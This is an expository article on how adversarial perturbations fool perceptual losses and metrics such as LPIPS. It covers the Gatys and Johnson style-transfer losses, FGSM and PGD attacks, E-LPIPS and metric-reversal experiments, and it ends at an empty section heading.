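# Adversarial robustness of perceptual losses in style transfer and super-resolution

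## What a perceptual loss is and where it can be attacked

A perceptual loss measures how different two images are by comparing the internal responses they produce in a neural network, instead of comparing their pixels. The network is usually a classifier, most often VGG, which Oxford researchers trained to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. Two images that produce similar responses inside VGG count as close, even where their pixels differ. Engineers use perceptual losses to train networks for style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of a given artwork, and super-resolution, which enlarges a small image and fills in plausible detail. They also use perceptual distances to grade the results.

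A perceptual loss shares a weakness with the classifier it is built on. Someone who knows the classifier's weights can compute an adversarial perturbation, a change to an image that is too faint for a person to notice but greatly changes the classifier's responses. The harm depends on the target, which could be a distance between images, a training run, a trained style-transfer network or an object detector that reuses VGG weights. Success against one does not guarantee success against another.

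### Why pixel distances disagree with people

The plainest way to compare an output image $\hat{y}$ with a target $y$ is pixel by pixel. For images with $C$ colour channels, height $H$ and width $W$, the pixel loss is

$$\ell_{pixel}(\hat{y},y)=\frac{\|\hat{y}-y\|_2^2}{CHW},$$

the average squared difference. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, with higher values for closer images.

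This formula treats every pixel as independent of its neighbours, unlike human vision. Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, give the example of two identical images offset by one pixel, which a person can hardly tell apart even though the pixel loss between them is large. If the images are black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift flips every pixel and the loss reaches its maximum. Blur produces the opposite error. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring an image changes its look a great deal but its pixel values only a little.

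The tolerance for blur matters most in training. A small image is compatible with many sharp enlargements, and a network trained on squared error minimizes its average error by producing their mean. If an edge could lie in either of two places, the mean is a grey band across both. This is why, according to *Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images* (2026), the optimum of a pure pixel loss is a slightly blurred image.

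Zhang and colleagues tested how well network features match human judgements of image similarity. They showed people a reference patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer (two-alternative forced choice). They collected about 484,000 judgements on distortions including noise, blur, compression and the outputs of real super-resolution programs. Distances between deep features matched people's choices better than PSNR or SSIM, an older formula for structural similarity. This held for several architectures, and also for networks trained without human labels. Networks with random weights did much worse, so training matters, not only architecture. Zhang and colleagues also used the judgements to calibrate LPIPS, a weighted feature distance that is now a common metric.

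All of those distortions came from ordinary image processing, and none were chosen to mislead the network. The result therefore describes average agreement and doesn't show how poor agreement could be in the worst case.

### Content loss and style loss

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, built style transfer on features of this kind. A convolutional network such as VGG consists of layers of filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. For a layer $l$ with $N_l$ filters and $M_l$ positions, all the responses fit in a matrix $F^l$, where $F^l_{ij}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $j$. Let $F^l$ belong to the image under construction and $P^l$ to the photograph. The content loss is

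$$\mathcal{L}_{content}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\left(F^l_{ij}-P^l_{ij}\right)^2 .$$

The content loss compares responses position by position, so it preserves the arrangement of the scene. How much else it preserves depends on the layer. Gatys and colleagues could rebuild an image almost perfectly from the low layers of VGG, but from the higher layers they recovered the objects and their layout, not the exact pixel values. For their content loss, they used the 19-layer version, VGG-19, and took the responses from conv4_2, the second convolution in the fourth of its five blocks.

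Style needs a comparison that ignores position. Gatys and colleagues used the Gram matrix, which holds one number for each pair of filters:

$$G^l_{ij}=\sum_k F^l_{ik}F^l_{jk}.$$

An entry is large when two filters respond strongly at the same places. Suppose that a layer has three positions, that one filter gives the responses (1, 0, 2) and that another gives (0, 1, 1). Their shared entry is 1·0 + 0·1 + 2·1 = 2. Shuffling the three positions, in the same order for both filters, leaves the entry at 2. The matrix therefore records which colours and strokes occur together and drops where they occur. With $A^l$ for the Gram matrix of the artwork, the style loss is

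$$\mathcal{L}_{style}=\sum_l w_l\,\frac{1}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G^l_{ij}-A^l_{ij}\right)^2 .$$

Gatys and colleagues summed the style loss over conv1_1, conv2_1, conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1, giving each layer a weight of 1/5. Their full objective is $\alpha\mathcal{L}_{content}+\beta\mathcal{L}_{style}$, with $\alpha/\beta$ set to $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-4}$ in their main examples.

To make a picture, the method starts from white noise. It runs the image through VGG, computes the two losses, backpropagates their gradient to the pixels and adjusts the pixels slightly, then repeats these steps. Only the pixels change, while VGG's weights stay fixed. Every new picture needs its own optimisation run.

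### The loss network and the transformation network

Johnson and colleagues optimised the weights $W$ of a transformation network $f_W$ instead of the pixels of the picture. Once trained, $f_W$ turns an input image into an output image in a single pass. During training, a loss network $\phi$, which is VGG with frozen weights, processes the output of $f_W$ to compute the perceptual losses. Their gradient is then backpropagated through $\phi$ to update $W$.

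The losses are those of Gatys and colleagues with a different normalisation. If $\phi_j(x)$ is the feature map at layer $j$, of size $C_j\times H_j\times W_j$, then

$$\ell_{feat}=\frac{\|\phi_j(\hat{y})-\phi_j(y)\|_2^2}{C_jH_jW_j},\qquad \ell_{style}=\sum_{a,b}\left(\hat{G}_{ab}-G_{ab}\right)^2 .$$

Here $\hat{G}$ and $G$ are the Gram matrices of $\hat{y}$ and $y$ at layer $j$, and the sum runs over all their entries. Johnson and colleagues also divided these matrices by $C_jH_jW_j$. They used VGG-16, a slightly shallower version, and computed the content loss at relu2_2 and the style loss at relu1_2, relu2_2, relu3_3 and relu4_3. Another small term encourages smooth output.

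Each artwork needs its own transformation network, which took about four hours to train on 80,000 photographs with one graphics card. The loss network is used only during training. For a 256 by 256 pixel image, the trained network took 0.015 seconds, compared with 15.86 seconds for 500 steps of the older optimisation method. A single pass through the trained network does about as well on the shared objective as 50 to 100 of those steps.

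For super-resolution, Johnson and colleagues used only the content loss, computed at relu2_2, with the true high-resolution image as the target. They also trained a second network on the pixel loss, with the same architecture and data. The perceptual-loss network produced sharper edges and finer detail at 4× and 8× enlargement, but it had lower PSNR and left a faint cross-hatch pattern visible under magnification. The PSNR comparison favors the pixel-loss network because it was trained directly on what PSNR measures.

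The loss network is used only during training, but it affects what the transformation network preserves afterwards. In the photographs restyled by Johnson and colleagues, people and cats' faces stay recognisable while backgrounds do not. They suggest that VGG, the loss network, has features for people and animals because it learned to classify images that contain them, so a network trained to preserve VGG's features preserves those subjects best.

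Perceptual losses are still used, for example to train the image autoencoders of generative models. These autoencoders, often called image tokenizers, compress a picture into a short code and decode it; a separate model then learns to generate codes. *Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images* lists the standard losses as a pixel loss, a perceptual loss and a GAN loss, which comes from a separate network that learns to tell real images from reconstructions. *Semantic One-Dimensional Tokenizer for Image Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) combines LPIPS with a loss on the features of ResNet, another classifier. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) gives exact weights: 1.0 for the mean absolute pixel error, 0.1 for LPIPS, 0.5 for the GAN loss, and 0.1 for a term that aligns the decoder's features with those of DINOv2, a separately trained vision network.

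NVIDIA also reports LPIPS as a test score, 0.0713 against 0.0855 for a competing tokenizer. A system trained to lower LPIPS should score well on it, so the result is weaker evidence of visual quality than it appears. PSNR also improved, from 26.08 to 29.57 decibels, while two no-reference measures of image quality were slightly lower. No attack was involved, but when the same distance is used for training and evaluation, any blind spot in it affects both.

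### How a small change moves a feature a long way

Attacks are usually kept small by a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the most that any pixel may change, written $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$ for a perturbation $\delta$. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an image with 8 bits per channel has steps of 1/255, and a budget of 8/255 allows each value to move by about 3 per cent of the range. A perturbation that uses the whole budget at every pixel leaves a PSNR of about 30 decibels, close to what NVIDIA's tokenizer reaches in ordinary reconstruction, with no attack. The two errors are therefore similar in size and differ mainly in direction.

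Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect of direction with a linear feature, that is, a weighted sum of pixels. Take 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 1/255 and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel then contributes 0.01/255 to the change, all the contributions have the same sign, and the feature moves by

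$$10{,}000\times 0.01\times\frac{1}{255}\approx 0.39 .$$

Now let the signs of the changes be random. The contributions mostly cancel; their expected sum is zero, and its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

$$\sqrt{10{,}000}\times 0.01\times\frac{1}{255}\approx 0.004 .$$

Both perturbations change every pixel by the smallest step an 8-bit file can store, but the coordinated one moves the feature a hundred times further than the random one. This ratio grows with image size, because the coordinated effect is proportional to the number of pixels $n$ and the random effect to $\sqrt{n}$.

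Deep networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear, over short distances, for the same arithmetic to hurt them, and they turned the argument into an attack. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the network's loss $L$ with respect to each pixel and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases $L$:

$$x_{adv}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

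On handwritten digits, with a large budget of 0.25, this single step gave one classifier an error rate of 89.4 per cent. Retraining the same kind of network with random noise of the same size hardly helped (86.2 and 90.4 per cent, for two types of noise), so resistance to random noise is a poor guide to resistance against an attacker. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from perturbed examples, cut the error to 17.9 per cent.

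One step is a crude search when the loss surface curves. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that later work found the one-step attack to underestimate worst-case vulnerability. The usual replacement is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their account of robustness:

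$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right).$$

The attacker takes a small step of size $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to its limit. The attacker then recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of digits and small photographs, so applying the conjecture to feature distances and image-producing networks is an extrapolation. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

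Against a perceptual loss the attacker needs no class label. The quantity to increase is the distance between the features of the perturbed image and those of the original:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\phi_j(x+\delta)-\phi_j(x)\|_2^2 .$$

This distance is at its minimum at $\delta=0$, so its gradient there is zero and a gradient step from the clean image leaves the image unchanged. The search therefore has to start from a random point inside the budget.

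All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the network's weights. VGG's weights are public. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the target network's weights, but may compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers to the target.

### Non-robust features

Goodfellow and colleagues had already written that if a network can put two identical-looking images in entirely different classes, distance in its feature space is a flawed stand-in for perceptual distance. Their linear argument explains how features can differ so much between such images, but not why a classifier would learn such sensitive features.

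*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) claims that classifiers learn non-robust features because these help predict labels. The paper defines a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates positively with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0$, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive under the worst perturbation within the budget. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust. It helps predict labels on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label by making an imperceptible change to the image. Training for accuracy does not favor either kind of feature.

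In their main experiment, they perturbed photographs slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned each one to a different class. For example, a picture of a dog still looked like a dog but was classified as a cat. They then relabelled the picture "cat" and trained a new classifier on thousands of images that looked mislabelled in this way. On normal photographs with correct labels, the new classifier reached 63.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set with ten classes, and 87.9 per cent on a reduced version of ImageNet, compared with 95.3 and 96.6 per cent after ordinary training. In a harsher variant, every class had one fixed wrong label, so the visible content pointed systematically to the wrong answer. The accuracies were still 43.7 and 64.4 per cent, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes.

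This does not show that every adversarial perturbation works through such features. Ilyas and colleagues cite a counterexample constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, and Gabriel Goh's estimate that robust features account for a little of the accuracy in the random-label version. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to humans. The claim that such features exist is still well supported, and a critique of perceptual losses needs only that claim.

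The claim may also explain why perturbations transfer between classifiers. Two classifiers trained on similar data tend to learn the same brittle patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns in one can reverse them in the other. In a test with five architectures, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by perturbations from the original classifier.

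Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, drew the connection to perceptual losses. Style transfer matches the features of a classifier, and if some of those features mean nothing to people, an image that matches them need not look right. Nakano used this point to explain why VGG works better for style transfer than other classifiers do. In a reply published with his comment, Ilyas and colleagues proposed a way to measure how vulnerable a single layer $f$ is. They divide the largest shift in its output that a small perturbation can cause, averaged over images, by the average distance between its outputs for two unrelated images. At a ratio of 1, an invisible change moves the features as far as replacing the image with an unrelated one.

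### Four things to attack

Some attacks target the perceptual distance when it is used as a metric. The attacker alters one of the compared images until the metric ranks them differently than people do. The loss network runs during the comparison and alone determines the score, so a perturbation that changes its features is sufficient. The wrong score can mislead anyone who uses it to choose between systems.

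A perceptual loss used as an objective can be attacked differently, through the images used in the optimisation. The method of Gatys and colleagues runs the loss network on the photograph and the artwork each time it makes a picture. Perturbing the photograph changes $P^l$ and perturbing the artwork changes $A^l$, so the optimisation works towards the wrong target. In the feed-forward method, an attacker has to tamper with the training images, and do so consistently enough across them to change the learned weights.

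A perceptual loss can also fail as an objective without an attacker. Reducing the loss by gradient descent through VGG is nearly the same procedure as PGD, but with the sign reversed and no limit on the size of the change. It can find images that match the target's features but look different from it. The cross-hatch pattern in Johnson and colleagues' images may be a mild case. Their model trained with a pixel loss had the same architecture and produced fewer artefacts, which suggests that the perceptual loss caused the pattern, though they did not investigate how it arose.

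Then there is the input of the trained transformation network. Here the attacker looks for a perturbation that spoils the output picture:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|f_W(x+\delta)-f_W(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The loss network $\phi$ does not appear in this expression because the trained system no longer contains it, so the attacker's gradient runs through $f_W$ alone. Fooling the loss network therefore does not necessarily fool the transformation network. A perturbation can change VGG's features greatly while $f_W$ smooths it out in its first layers and returns almost the same image as before. Conversely, a super-resolution network trained only with a pixel loss may still be vulnerable to small changes in its input. Training with a perceptual loss shapes how $f_W$ behaves on the training images but does not guarantee similar behaviour on slightly perturbed versions of them.

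Some carry-over is still plausible, because the transformation network may have learned some of VGG's brittle patterns. It was trained with a loss computed from VGG's features, and the well-preserved people and animals in its output show that those features influenced what it learned. Feeding the perturbed images to the transformation network would test this.

The remaining targets are other systems built on the same features. Many detectors and segmentation models start from a pretrained classifier's weights and add their own layers. An attack that perturbs an image to disrupt VGG's features, without targeting a particular task, may disable several of these systems at once. But further training changes the pretrained weights, and the added layers may not rely on the features that the attack changed most. To show that the attack transfers, an experimenter has to run the perturbed images through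 the second system and compare the drop in performance with the drop caused by random noise of the same size. Otherwise, the drop could simply reflect the second system's sensitivity to noise.

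## Fooling the LPIPS distance

Attacks on perceptual distances have concentrated on LPIPS, the calibrated feature distance of Zhang and colleagues. These attacks cause LPIPS to assign small distances to very different images and large distances to nearly identical ones.

### How LPIPS computes a distance

To compare an image $x$ with another image $x_0$, LPIPS runs both through a pretrained classifier and collects the responses at several layers (five for VGG). At layer $l$, each position $(h,w)$ has a vector of responses, with one number per channel. LPIPS divides every such vector by its own length, which gives $\hat{y}^l_{hw}$ for $x$ and $\hat{y}^l_{0hw}$ for $x_0$. It subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies each channel's difference by a fixed weight (the operation written $\odot$), and sums the squares. The last steps are an average over positions and a sum over layers:

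$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|w_l\odot\left(\hat{y}^l_{hw}-\hat{y}^l_{0hw}\right)\right\|_2^2 .$$

If every weight is 1, the LPIPS distance is equivalent to a cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the two response vectors. In a layer with two channels, the responses (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8) when divided by their lengths, so the distance between them is zero. The responses (0.03, 0.04) and (0.04, 0.03) are almost equal before this division, but after it they are as far apart as (3, 4) and (4, 3). A tiny change in the responses can therefore affect the distance as much in parts of an image where the classifier responds weakly as a much larger change does where it responds strongly.

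In the standard version, Zhang and colleagues fitted only the weights $w_l$ to human judgements. VGG has 1,472 of them, one for each channel in the five layers. They adjusted the weights to help a small additional network predict which image people preferred in a forced-choice question, given the two distances. They also tried retraining all of the classifier's weights on the judgements, which improved agreement on their own distortions but lowered it on the outputs of real programs, such as those for super-resolution. The standard version therefore keeps the classifier unchanged, including its sensitivity to adversarial perturbations, and calibration can only increase or decrease the weight of each channel.

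Zhang and colleagues collected fewer than half a million human judgements, too few to cover every direction in which an image can change. Even a colour patch of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 dimensions.

Each metric's score was the share of human votes it matched. If four of five people chose one patch and the metric did too, it earned 80 per cent for that question. Because people disagree with each other, a perfect score is impossible, and the average human score was 73.9 per cent. Squared pixel distance, a crude measure, scored 63.2 per cent, only about eleven points below the human average. The uncalibrated classifiers scored between 67.0 and 68.9 per cent.

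### Two ways to make the distance wrong

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, started from the premise that a perceptual distance should be large when people see a large difference between two images and small when people see them as similar. They built a separate attack against each of these conditions and ran both on 30 photographs from OpenImages, with full access to the metric's weights.

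To break the first condition, they took a source photograph $a$ and an unrelated target photograph $b$. They then searched for an image $x$ that came as close as possible to $b$ in pixel terms while its LPIPS distance from $a$ stayed within a limit:

$$\min_x\ \|x-b\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(a,x)\le\varepsilon .$$

They set the limit $\varepsilon$, which they call the anchor distance, to the distance between $a$ and a slightly noisy copy of $a$. With a trustworthy metric, $x$ would have to look about as close to $a$ as the noisy copy does. Under LPIPS with VGG features, the search moved on average 16.2 times the anchor distance away from $a$, as measured in pixels, and 15.2 times with SqueezeNet, a much smaller classifier. These images look very different from $a$, yet their LPIPS distance from it is no greater than the noisy copy's.

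The opposite attack keeps the pixels almost unchanged and pushes the LPIPS distance as high as it will go:

$$\max_x\ d(a,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|a-x\|_2^2\le\varepsilon .$$

Kettunen and colleagues divided the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a nearly indistinguishable copy of it by the average distance between different photographs in the dataset. This ratio reached 3.12 with VGG and 1.74 with SqueezeNet. With VGG, the copy was therefore more than three times as far from the original as an unrelated photograph would be on average. The measure resembles the ratio that Ilyas and colleagues proposed for single layers.

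The experiment used pixel distance in place of human observers, supported by the pictures themselves. This is reasonable for the second attack, because an image whose pixels have hardly changed will look the same. It is less reliable for the first, because a harmless change such as a small shift can also produce a large pixel distance. In this case, however, the search moved the image towards a different photograph, and the published examples show that the content changed.

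### E-LPIPS

Kettunen and colleagues then tried to repair the metric without retraining the classifier. Their version, E-LPIPS (the E stands for "ensembled"), compares many randomly altered versions of the two images and averages the results:

$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_T\left[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x),T(y))\right].$$

Each draw of $T$ applies the same alteration to both images. It shifts them by up to seven pixels, may mirror them or swap their horizontal and vertical axes, shuffles the three colour channels, and multiplies each channel by a random factor between 0.2 and 1. It also shrinks them by a whole-number factor from 1 to 8. Small factors are more likely, and about two thirds of draws leave the size unchanged. A perturbation tuned to one arrangement of pixels may have little effect once the image has been mirrored or shrunk, so an attacker has to find one that works across most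 draws.

There are three further changes, all inside the distance:

- E-LPIPS compares responses at every convolutional layer and also compares the input colours directly. Ordinary LPIPS uses only the last layer at each resolution.
- It applies dropout, which randomly switches off 1 per cent of the responses in each layer.
- It replaces max pooling with average pooling.

Pooling shrinks a classifier's feature maps. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block. For a block with the values 5, 3, 1 and 2, it outputs 5, even if an attacker raises the 3 to 4. Average pooling would raise its output from 2.75 to 3, so the change would reach the later layers.

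One random draw per step is usually enough for training, but Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 draws for an accurate distance. A single evaluation takes about 10 per cent longer than LPIPS with VGG, or 20 per cent longer when it also computes gradients.

They repeated both attacks on the new metric. The attacker knew the whole defence and computed gradients through the random transformations. This technique, called expectation over transformation, had already defeated similar defences for classifiers.

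| Metric | Drift at a fixed metric distance (multiples of the anchor distance) | Inflated distance between near-identical images (multiples of the dataset mean) | Agreement with people (2AFC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, VGG | 16.2 | 3.12 | 68.65% |
| LPIPS, SqueezeNet | 15.2 | 1.74 | 70.07% |
| E-LPIPS | 3.0 | 0.63 | 69.16% |

Both attacks lost about four fifths of their effect against VGG features, but the metric is still far from safe. A small perturbation produces a distance of 0.63, almost two thirds of that between unrelated photographs. Kettunen and colleagues add that, at the same pixel distance, this perturbation is easier to see than the one in the attack on LPIPS, which partly justifies the higher score.

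E-LPIPS did not lose agreement with human judgments. It uses VGG, so the closest comparison is LPIPS on VGG, which it beats by half a point. LPIPS on SqueezeNet does slightly better than both. For these scores, Kettunen and colleagues fitted the channel weights without the random transformations and applied them only during testing.

E-LPIPS became more robust as its components were added in turn. On the 30 images, the drift in the first attack was 16.3 times the anchor distance for plain LPIPS. Using all layers, including the input colours, and average pooling brought it to 14.5. Shifts, rotations and swaps lowered it to 10.8, colour changes to 6.3, multiple scales to 4.6 and dropout to 3.0. Colour changes made the largest single difference, but the components were added in only one order, and their individual effects might differ in another. Most of the gain came from the random transformations.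 This makes it less likely that E-LPIPS did better merely because including the input colours adds a pixel distance, which directly penalises the drift that this attack measures.

### What the curvature shows

The two attacks suggest that LPIPS is far too sensitive to some changes and almost insensitive to others. Kettunen and colleagues checked this by measuring how the distance grows around a fixed image $x_0$ when a small change $v$ is added. Since the gradient vanishes at $v=0$, the first term that matters is quadratic:

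$$d(x_0,x_0+v)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,v^{T}Hv .$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the distance. Each of its eigenvalues measures how steeply the distance rises along a particular direction in pixel space. A small change to the image produces a large distance if it lies along a direction with a large eigenvalue, as in the second attack, while even a large change barely affects the distance if the eigenvalue is near zero, as in the first. The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

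For a colour image of 400 by 400 pixels, $H$ is a 480,000 by 480,000 matrix, too large to calculate in full. Kettunen and colleagues estimated the extreme eigenvalues by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by the matrix repeatedly until one direction dominates. They averaged over ten images and divided by the mean eigenvalue to make the two metrics comparable. The largest eigenvalue was 4,540 for LPIPS and 375 for E-LPIPS. The smallest was about 0.0000055 for LPIPS and 0.0086 for E-LPIPS. The condition numbers were about 112 million for LPIPS and 25,600 for E-LPIPS.

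The distance grows with the square of the change, so the square root of the condition number is easier to interpret. For small changes, an image can move about 10,600 times as far along the flattest direction of LPIPS as along the steepest one for the same increase in distance. For E-LPIPS the factor is 160.

Kettunen and colleagues measured the smallest eigenvalues and the condition numbers in an easier setting than they used for the largest eigenvalues, because the randomness in E-LPIPS makes very small eigenvalues hard to estimate. They used images of 64 by 64 pixels, turned dropout off, and replaced the fresh random transformations with a fixed set of 256. The figure of 25,600 therefore describes a weakened version of the metric. Results improved as they enlarged the fixed set, so they expect the full version to do better still.

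A low condition number does not by itself make a distance better. Squared pixel distance has a condition number of exactly 1, because it treats all directions alike, but it agrees with human judgments less well than LPIPS does. Human vision is also more sensitive to some changes than to others. The figures matter because they are consistent with the attacks. LPIPS has extremely steep and extremely flat directions, and gradient searches find both.

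### Why random transformations help a distance

Random transformations had failed as a defence for classifiers, because attackers could average their gradients over many random draws and find perturbations that worked on most of them. Kettunen and colleagues tested random transformations on LPIPS against the same kind of attack and still saw a large improvement. They attribute the difference to the number of values an attacker must control. Fooling a classifier only requires changing the values in its output layer, for example by raising the score of one wrong class, whereas fooling LPIPS requires controlling the network's hidden responses at every position in all the layers that enter the sum.

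This explanation suits the first attack best, because there the attacker must change the picture while keeping every compared response close to its original value, and each new transformation adds more responses to control. The second attack, which inflates the distance, is easier because the attacker only has to raise a sum and can do so through whichever responses change most easily. The 0.63 that remains in the second attack is consistent with this. Kettunen and colleagues call their evidence for the explanation preliminary and claim no theoretical guarantee, so a stronger attack might regain some of the lost effectiveness. Later metrics, including R-LPIPS, LipSim and versions of the image-and-text network CLIP hardened against attack, change the feature extractor itself.

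### Training as a search for blind spots

Kettunen and colleagues argue that training a network against a metric can be adversarial, because the optimiser may drive the network to nonsensical results if the metric cannot distinguish similar images from dissimilar ones.

The first attack shows that, for any photograph, LPIPS assigns a small distance to many images that look quite different from it. The attack pushes the image towards another photograph, whereas ordinary training only fails to correct changes that LPIPS misses. Training should therefore produce patterns and discolourations where LPIPS barely changes, but seldom a completely different picture. A pixel loss helps correct these errors because it penalises every departure from the target. This may be one reason why practical recipes, such as NVIDIA's, add LPIPS to a pixel loss instead of using it alone.

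An averaging experiment shows the problem without an attacker. Kettunen and colleagues took ten copies of an image, each with different random noise, and searched for the image with the smallest total squared distance to all ten. Because the copies look alike, people would expect the result to look like them. Minimizing pixel distance gives the pixel average, which looks different because the noise cancels out. The image found under LPIPS looked even less like the copies, while the one found under E-LPIPS kept most of their appearance. The same happened with ten slightly shifted copies, whose pixel average is a blur.

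Kettunen and colleagues used different losses to train a network of 10 million parameters to remove random noise from photographs, and also to train for 4× super-resolution. E-LPIPS gave consistently somewhat better results than LPIPS, both numerically and visually, but they describe the average differences as not large. The clearer advantage was that they never saw training on E-LPIPS settle into strange solutions, as training on LPIPS occasionally did with some network designs. Training took equally long with both.

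A transformation network has less freedom than a search over pixels because it must use one set of weights for every photograph in the training set. It may therefore be unable to learn pixel changes that lower the distance for only a single image. This would explain why a fivefold improvement in robustness to attack led to only a small improvement in restoration.

The effect was much larger in a later paper, *Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs* (2024), in which Kang, Zhang and colleagues set out to train a fast image generator to reproduce in one step what Stable Diffusion produces in many. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed code of each picture, but ordinary LPIPS can only compare finished pictures. Decoding the codes and computing LPIPS took 117 milliseconds and 15 gigabytes of extra memory per training step, so they trained a VGG network directly on the codes and calibrated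 it on the human judgements used for LPIPS. The new distance, LatentLPIPS, agreed with people about as well as the original.

LatentLPIPS produced wavy, patchy artefacts when used as a training loss. To find out why, Kang and colleagues removed the generator and optimised a single random latent code to match a target code. The result roughly resembled the target with ordinary LPIPS, but the optimisation did not converge with LatentLPIPS. When they applied random transformations to both codes at every step, following E-LPIPS, they recovered the target almost perfectly. The final loss took 12.1 milliseconds and used 0.6 gigabytes of memory.

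Kang and colleagues conclude that LatentLPIPS, which is computed on latent codes, has more blind spots than LPIPS, which is computed on pixels, and that random transformations are critical for it. They also suspect that its loss surface is badly shaped, which could cause the search to get stuck. That is a somewhat different problem from reaching a low distance at the wrong image, but random transformations could fix either. LatentLPIPS matched human judgements about as well as LPIPS and still failed at reconstructing one image, which shows that agreement with people is a poor test of a training loss.

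### Reversing a choice between two images

Kettunen and colleagues measured how much an attack can change a distance. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested whether a small perturbation can change which of two images a metric ranks closer to a reference. They took the forced-choice questions of Zhang and colleagues and perturbed the image ranked closer until the metric ranked it further away than the other. The perturbation is too faint to change a person's answer, so a reversal is an error by the metric.

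This design allows a fair comparison between metrics with different scales, because the same percentage rise can mean different things for different scores. To avoid close calls, Ghildyal and Liu kept only the 12,227 questions, out of 36,344, on which all five people had agreed. The table gives the share of each metric's correct answers that an attack reversed. WaDIQaM-FR is a neural network that predicts image quality, and DISTS compares overall statistics of deep features instead of comparing the features position by position.

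| Metric | Correct before attack | Reversed by one-step attack | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 79.7% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3% | 87% | almost 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8% | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 27% | 21% | 67% |

PGD could move each value by just under 4 of the 255 brightness levels. The one-step attack had a higher limit, a little over 6 levels, which is why it sometimes outperformed PGD. The successful PGD images for LPIPS differed from the originals by 1.0 to 1.3 levels on average (root mean square), far less than the 8-level limit common in attacks on classifiers. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that the changes were imperceptible.

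The one-pixel attack needs the metric's scores but not its weights. It searches a 64 by 64 patch for one pixel whose change reverses the ranking. Calling such a change imperceptible is more debatable. In an example from the paper, the average difference over the patch is 1.38 levels, so the altered pixel changed by tens of levels and may be visible as a speck. A person would still be unlikely to change their ranking because of it, but the attack reversed the ranking given by LPIPS with AlexNet in 82 per cent of cases.

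In these results, higher accuracy does not imply greater robustness. LPIPS is much more accurate than pixel distance, but its results are much easier to reverse with PGD. DISTS is also highly accurate and has the lowest PGD reversal rate in the table, so a metric built on deep features need not be as fragile as LPIPS. However, changing a single pixel still reversed two thirds of DISTS's correct results.

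The attack's success rate also depends on how close the two candidates are. Ghildyal and Liu repeated the PGD attack on 256 by 256 pixel images from two other collections. From PieAPP, they kept only questions where people strongly preferred one candidate, and the attack reversed 6.1 per cent of pixel distance's correct answers and 73.3 per cent of those from LPIPS with AlexNet. On a collection from an image compression contest, the rates were 99.5 and 100 per cent. Pixel distance thus lost its apparent robustness when the candidates were hard to separate. Comparisons of compression or super-resolution programs are often this close, with several good outputs and small differences in score.

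To cheat in such a comparison, someone would improve the losing image's score. Ghildyal and Liu tested this reverse attack on LPIPS with AlexNet, and it succeeded for 59.9 per cent of the correct answers. They also note that an uploader could evade copyright detection by perturbing a protected picture until an automatic comparison no longer matched it to the original.

### Transfer between metrics

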